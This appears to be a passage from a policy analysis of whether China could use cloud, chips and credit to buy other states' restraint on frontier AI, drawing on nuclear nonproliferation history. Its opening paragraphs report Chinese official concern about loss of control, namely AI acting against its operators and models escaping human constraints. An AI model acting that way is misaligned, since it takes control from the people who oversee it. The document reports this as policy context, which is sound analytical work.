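Chinese officials also take seriously the risk of people losing control of AI, meaning that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In his 2023 initiative, Xi asked developers to always keep AI under human control. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists preventing loss of control as one of its principles. The commerce ministry gave the same danger as one reason for its draft export rules in October 2026.

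The Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November 2026 with the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay is not policy, but the party publishes such warnings in *Qiushi* deliberately.

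Other official language is harder to interpret. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin named "security and controllability" as a principle of China's approach, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" has often meant that a system does not depend on foreign suppliers, or that the state can supervise it. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety". A speech that calls for controllable AI may therefore not be about AI systems that resist their operators.

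China and the United States held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side also complained about American technology restrictions. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a real but modest commitment to restraint, and it applied equally to both countries.

A Chinese government worried about losing control of AI would naturally start with the countries where developers train the most capable models, mostly the United States and China, by regulating its own companies and negotiating with Washington. A promise of restraint from Kenya or Laos would hardly reduce the danger, since neither is close to training a frontier model. Partners' promises could matter more if wealthy partners built very large computing centers, or if developers moved abroad to escape limits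 at home. For now, Chinese concern about losing control is much better evidence that Beijing might accept limits on its own AI development than that it wants to buy restraint from its partners.

### Customers, votes or safety

Analysts disagree about what Beijing wants from its partners. Some think it mainly wants them to use Chinese technology. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether members with little technology of their own will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. Cronin similarly warns that China's AI offers could bind partners more tightly than debt did. WAICO's work on standards and on matching buyers with suppliers supports this view. If China is mainly seeking customers, it has no reason to ask them to do less with AI, although it might prefer that they rent Chinese models rather than train their own.

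Basu, whom Magliveras cites, expects Beijing to use WAICO's work to shape UN discussions. Magliveras argues that this could succeed because, if WAICO had detailed rules first, UN negotiators would find them hard to ignore. The UN's new forum on AI governance, which first met in July 2026, cannot make binding rules, and no AI treaty is in preparation.

WAICO's 38 members are only a fifth of the UN's membership, and they do not always agree. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but were missing from the August list, although Sytnik, another analyst cited by Magliveras, sees WAICO as a BRICS offshoot. China has also won support at the UN without WAICO. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping developing countries build AI skills.

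Sheehan's comment on the *Qiushi* essay supports a third reading, in which Chinese leaders are becoming more worried about safety. Only this reading of the three could lead Beijing to ask partners for restraint. It is compatible with the other two, because a government can worry about the most powerful systems and still want to sell ordinary ones.

WAICO's plans so far fit the first two readings better. Its three priorities are building skills, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. Joint work on AI's risks is one of the agreement's four purposes but not one of these priorities. If safety came to matter more, the Council might ask members to report very large training runs or to let outsiders test their most capable models, and China would have more to report than all the other members combined.

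## Whether infrastructure could pay for restraint on frontier AI

Beijing is not known to have asked any partner to stay out of frontier AI. If Beijing did ask, the partner would weigh the infrastructure on offer against what it would give up by agreeing. A simple calculation shows which governments might accept.

### The price of a promise

Let *B* be the value today of the Chinese offer, counting only what it adds to the best help the partner could get without promising anything. The partner's chance of reaching the frontier if it tries is *p*, success is worth *V*, and trying costs *K*. An attempt is then worth *pV* − *K* on average, and a government that cares only about the average outcome accepts the offer if

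*B* ≥ *pV* − *K*

Suppose, for illustration, that China offers a partner cloud service, equipment and cheap credit worth $50 million a year more than the best alternative, for ten years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the offer is worth about $386 million today. Suppose also that reaching the frontier would be worth $50 billion to the partner and that an attempt would cost $2.2 billion.

| Chance of reaching the frontier | Average value of an attempt | Response to the offer |
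|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −$1.7 billion | Would abstain without payment |
| 5 percent | $300 million | Accepts |
| 10 percent | $2.8 billion | Refuses |

A state with a 1 percent chance would lose money by trying, so China would be paying it not to do something it wouldn't have done anyway. A state with a 10 percent chance would want at least $2.8 billion to hold back, or about $363 million a year. The offer changes the decision only of states whose chance lies between 4.4 percent, where an attempt starts to pay, and about 5.2 percent, where the offer no longer makes up for giving up the attempt. The width of that range is *B* divided by *V*, here less than one percentage point. No government can estimate its chances that precisely, but an offer that is tiny compared with the prize will change few decisions.

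Free downloadable models also affect the result. If they reduced *V* from $50 billion to $40 billion, the state with a 5 percent chance would abstain without payment.

A higher cost would have the same effect. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the price of a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors at $3 billion to $5 billion. If an attempt cost $4 billion, it would not be worth making for any state with less than an 8 percent chance of success.

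Governments also care about danger and prestige. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a similar calculation for the leading powers, which includes how risky they believe AI is. A government that feared a catastrophe would value success less and need a smaller payment, while one that feared a hostile neighbor might value success far more.

### Which governments an offer could move

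Woodward and Rogoyski find no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier AI. Most hosts of Chinese infrastructure probably belong in the first row of the table. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, roughly 3,000 times the annual payment in the example. The offer might persuade a middle-income country with cheap electricity, good engineers and little access to American chips, but there can't be many such countries.

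An offer of $386 million would be generous by the standards of past Chinese projects. At the same 5 percent discount rate, a typical concessional loan of $100 million includes a subsidy worth about $27 million, so China would have to make about 14 such loans to match the offer.

China would also struggle to tell which governments were worth paying. A government with no real chance of building frontier AI could announce a national project and wait for an offer. If ten governments did so and only one had a 5 percent chance of success, China would spend $3.9 billion to stop one program that would probably have failed.

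### Benefits that China could withdraw

A partner that accepts must still want to keep its promise years later, after it has received any cable or building. If China delivered the whole $386 million as a data center in the first year, the state with a 5 percent chance of reaching the frontier could keep the data center and still gain $300 million on average by trying.

A lender could respond to a breach by demanding early repayment. On a $100 million loan at 2 percent over 20 years, with five years' grace, a demand at the end of year 5 would cost the borrower about $18 million if it could borrow the money elsewhere at 5 percent. A government that couldn't borrow elsewhere would suffer much more, but such a government is unlikely to be near the AI frontier.

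Only benefits still to come, such as cloud service, software updates and new chips, give the partner a continuing reason to comply. That incentive weakens as the agreement nears its end. With five years left, $50 million a year is worth $216 million. If another supplier then offered enough chips to raise the state's chance of success from 5 to 6 percent, an attempt would be worth $800 million, about twice what the Chinese offer was worth at the start.

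Nuclear fuel shows that a benefit of this kind can induce restraint. In the 1970s, Taiwan and South Korea had nuclear weapons programs and planned power reactors that depended on American supplies. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) describes a 1977 meeting at which most Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands. Reactors would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States made a similar threat to South Korea, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programs in the late 1970s.

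Washington was also threatening to stop protecting them, which probably mattered at least as much. China has almost no formal allies, so it could rarely make that threat. A reactor also uses up its fuel, while an AI chip can work for years after its maker stops supporting it. Cloud service is the closest equivalent to fuel, since a customer can't stockpile it.

### Why hosts would resist

China might cut off a service for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a quarrel over Taiwan. If the host expects a 10 percent chance of that each year, the value of the offer in the example falls from $386 million to about $236 million, and the state with a 5 percent chance refuses. A 5 percent annual risk of a cutoff reduces the value to about $300 million, barely enough to persuade that state.

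Governments recently saw how quickly a supplier's country can withdraw an AI service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The French president then warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on July 1.

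Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny its GPS signal in a crisis, even though they had been allies for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that depend on foreign AI to run open-weight models on infrastructure they control, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A host that did this would have less to fear from a Chinese cutoff, and so less reason to keep its promise of restraint.

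African governments may be especially wary. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that outside powers have undermined African sovereignty for so long that the continent has every reason to protect it in technology policy. They already see Chinese cloud companies' dominance as a problem for African regulators and have similar worries about American companies.

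### Rival suppliers and doubts about Beijing

A rival could defeat the bargain without matching the Chinese offer. If an American supplier improved its unconditional offer by $12 million a year, the Chinese offer would be worth only $293 million more than the alternative, and the state with a 5 percent chance would refuse it.

The rival could also be Chinese. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an American-led agreement that trades AI benefits for safety rules, and he worries that it would have to compete with "more laissez-faire" Chinese aid. Beijing would face the same competition from its own companies. If it attached a condition to Huawei's equipment, it would have to keep ZTE from selling similar equipment without one.

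Washington has reasons to make competing offers. CNAS (2025) recommended that it support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing of their own. CNAS also wanted safeguards on American-backed data centers in the Gulf so that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would not overtake the United States in computing. This is close to an American version of trading infrastructure for restraint. The Emirates have already accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for access to American technology, so a rich government will accept political conditions on AI infrastructure if the supplier offers something it can't easily get elsewhere.

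The partner would also have to trust China to keep delivering for ten years. Much of the money that China promised the Philippines in 2016 never arrived. More recently, Beijing has proposed restricting technology it had encouraged companies to sell. Draft export controls from October 2026 would ban exports of AI agents designed for national defense or critical information infrastructure, according to PBS News. A government that expected Chinese agents to help protect its power grid might not get them.

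A partner could reasonably ask why it should stop developing frontier AI while China continues. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons expect access to nuclear energy and some restraint from the nuclear powers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that the nuclear powers undermine this system if they fail to provide the benefits or the restraint. If China offered only infrastructure, partners would get benefits but no restraint from China.

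### Checking that a partner complies

Very large training runs need very large data centers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, should be distinguishable from civilian AI work by its size and chips. That could change if developers learned to split a run across many sites or needed much less computing power.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a secret data center would be much less likely if the major powers tracked the location of every AI chip. China could track the Ascend chips that Huawei exports, but a government that meant to cheat would prefer chips Beijing didn't know about, probably Nvidia's. China would need American help to find those.

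O'Keefe proposes that experts from an international body inspect members and members evaluate one another. Mechanisms inside the chips might one day report how their owners used them. But he admits that nobody knows whether these measures can work at a cost governments would accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also questions whether governments would agree to the necessary monitoring.

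A supplier that works inside the country does have a better view of what happens there. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons program in 15 percent of assessments when the country also had a nuclear energy program, and in 52 percent when it did not. The energy programs gave analysts more to watch, including foreign purchases and visible reactors.

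However, the same analysts overestimated the weapons program in 48 percent of assessments of countries with energy programs, compared with 15 percent for countries without them. The sample may be unrepresentative, since officials choose what to declassify. If the pattern carries over to AI, China would be more likely to notice a breach in a country full of Chinese equipment, but it would also wrongly accuse more hosts. These mistakes would add to hosts' risk of losing the service.

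### Civilian nuclear aid and weapons programs

Some infrastructure would make it easier for the partner to break its promise. If China spent the $386 million on chips, buildings and power lines that an AI program could use, an attempt would cost the partner about $1.8 billion instead of $2.2 billion. A state with a 4 percent chance of success, which would have abstained even without payment, would then gain $186 million on average by trying.

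Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid restrained weapons programs. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons program and to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

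Miller doubts that nuclear energy itself was the cause. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, so Miller counted reactors instead of agreements. He lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programs between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons.

| Country's situation, 1954 to 2000 | Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year |
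|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17 percent |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25 percent |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51 percent |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20 percent |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but countries that build reactors also tend to have more industry, which makes weapons easier to build. When Miller controlled for wealth and industry, most of the difference disappeared, and he found no significant effect in any of his nine main statistical models. He acknowledges that the tests have limited power because weapons programs are rare. The 0.51 percent, for instance, represents only about four programs. The tests could therefore miss a moderate effect.

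Another reason for caution about Fuhrmann's result is that suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, as he found in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009). Countries with powerful enemies had reason to want a bomb anyway, so the agreements may have caused less proliferation than the raw correlation suggests.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. The agreements Fuhrmann studied include training and small research projects, which can teach useful skills without making a country dependent on imported fuel. The power programs Miller studied attract attention from foreign intelligence agencies and usually need fuel that other countries can cut off.

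Chips that the host owns and courses for its engineers resemble the assistance that worried Fuhrmann. Renting a cloud service is more like importing fuel. A partner that only rents will learn less about building large AI systems and depend more on its supplier, so a government offering infrastructure in exchange for restraint should prefer renting out cloud services to providing chips or training engineers.

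### Proposals for trading AI benefits for restraint

Western researchers have published several plans for trading infrastructure and other benefits for restraint on frontier AI. Under O'Keefe's plan, members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep non-members from developing high-risk ones. Recipients could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them, reserved capacity to run them, training, and cash. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

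O'Keefe also notes that a badly designed program could let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. The benefits have to be useful enough to attract members without giving them the means to defect.

Other plans rely more on exclusion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Trager and others in which a country seeking certification would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, which would then lose customers and suppliers.

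China could copy the benefits these plans offer more easily than their threat of exclusion. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe produce more than 90 percent of the value in the chip supply chain. Members of an American-led agreement would therefore fear losing the world's best chips, while a partner that refused a Chinese offer would lose only what China supplies.

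Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), describe three ways to share the gains from AI: resources such as computing power, access to finished systems, and profits. Access suits a bargain over restraint best, because the supplier can withdraw it and the recipient doesn't learn to build the system. Profits would also work if they arrived every year. But GovAI lists technological self-determination among the reasons people call for benefit sharing, and access alone will not satisfy a country that wants AI so that it can depend less on others.

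### Three ways to design the offer

| | Metered access to hosted compute | Conditional cloud credit | Joint US–Chinese offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host gets | Reserved time on chips that a Chinese company runs | A monthly sum to spend on approved cloud services | Chips, models or cloud services from both countries |
| What the suppliers can monitor | Work at that site | Work on the approved clouds | Work on both countries' clouds, and sales of both countries' chips |
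| What a breach would cost the host | The reserved computing time | Future credit | Access to both main suppliers |
| Main weakness | The host could seize the machines | The host could replace it fairly easily | Beijing and Washington would have to trust each other |

With metered access, a Chinese company could build a data center in the host country and keep ownership of the chips. Ministries would use it to run models, and the contract would forbid training runs above an agreed size. The politicians who signed the deal would have a building to show for it, and the data would stay in the country. But because the chips would be on the host's territory, a government that decided to break its promise could send police to seize the center, although it would then have to run it without the company's engineers.

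Cloud credit leaves no physical asset that could be seized. It could begin within weeks, and China could raise or lower it as the partner's needs changed. A partner could also spend the credit on ordinary government services, so it would be useful even to a country with few AI engineers. To protect the partner from an arbitrary political cutoff by Beijing, China could deposit a year's credit with a neutral institution that released it monthly unless independent experts found a breach. However, China would have to accept outsiders' judgment, and punishing a real violation would take longer.

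### A joint offer from China and the United States

If the United States and China both made their help conditional on restraint, a partner could no longer turn to one to avoid the other's condition. Suppose American suppliers offer a partner help worth $100 million a year without conditions, and China offers $150 million a year in return for restraint. China's offer adds only $50 million a year. If Washington also required restraint, a partner that refused both offers would forgo the full $150 million a year, worth $1.16 billion over ten years. The offer could then persuade states with up to a 6.7 percent chance of reaching the frontier, compared with 5.2 percent before, without either country spending more.

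Few other suppliers could fill the gap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. But a joint offer from the two would not persuade the state with a 10 percent chance, and it would look even more like a monopoly than a Chinese offer alone.

Cooperation between rivals has some precedent. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements during the Cold War while competing to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries. The Quincy Institute argues that offers to countries seeking nuclear weapons are more attractive when several suppliers and guarantors support them. Sanctions also do more damage when they cut off several sources of supply.

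The two powers could find it easier to agree on restricting other countries than each other, because neither would have to slow its own program. They already have a channel for discussing it. PBS News reported in October 2026 that the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

A joint offer would require much more trust than notification does, because each government would have to tell the other about chips and customers that it now treats as secret. The Quincy Institute's account of nuclear diplomacy is discouraging. Washington abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and China has increasingly opposed further sanctions on North Korea. A partner would therefore have reason to doubt that a joint promise would last.

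### The best case for a bargain

China would do better to ask for less than complete abstention. Suppose it asked the state with a 10 percent chance of success to accept safety tests and limits on its most dangerous systems, and these reduced the value of success by 5 percent. The state would lose $250 million on average by agreeing, less than the $386 million on offer. China could therefore use infrastructure to obtain limits from a government that would never agree to stop. It could also obtain reports on large training runs, which would burden the partner little and make any later agreement easier to check.

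It may also make sense to offer inducements early, before a country has begun the activity it would give up. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes American nuclear agreements with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan that met what officials called the "Gold Standard". A country that accepts this standard promises not to make nuclear fuel, because fuel making can bring it close to having a bomb. Neither the UAE nor Taiwan was making fuel at the time, so they gave up little. A government that couldn't train a frontier model anyway might make a similar promise about AI in return for cheap cloud service.

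Such a promise could become valuable later. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a training run that needs 64,000 chips today would need only 1,000. The model would no longer be at the frontier, but it would be just as dangerous if misused. China would therefore have to keep paying after the partner became able to train such a model.

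Infrastructure can also influence a government's choices without any promise. Sweden started a nuclear energy program in the 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By 1963 its officials had found that reactors running on enriched uranium were cheaper than the type better suited to making weapons material. Miller writes that Washington kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage that choice, and the fuel came with American inspections. Sweden's growing dependence on American technology was a significant reason it gave up the bomb, though not the only one.

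China could try to encourage restraint on frontier AI by offering other governments cheap, reliable hosted AI, which would need no secret clause or inspectors. The offer would probably not tempt a government that wanted frontier AI for its army.
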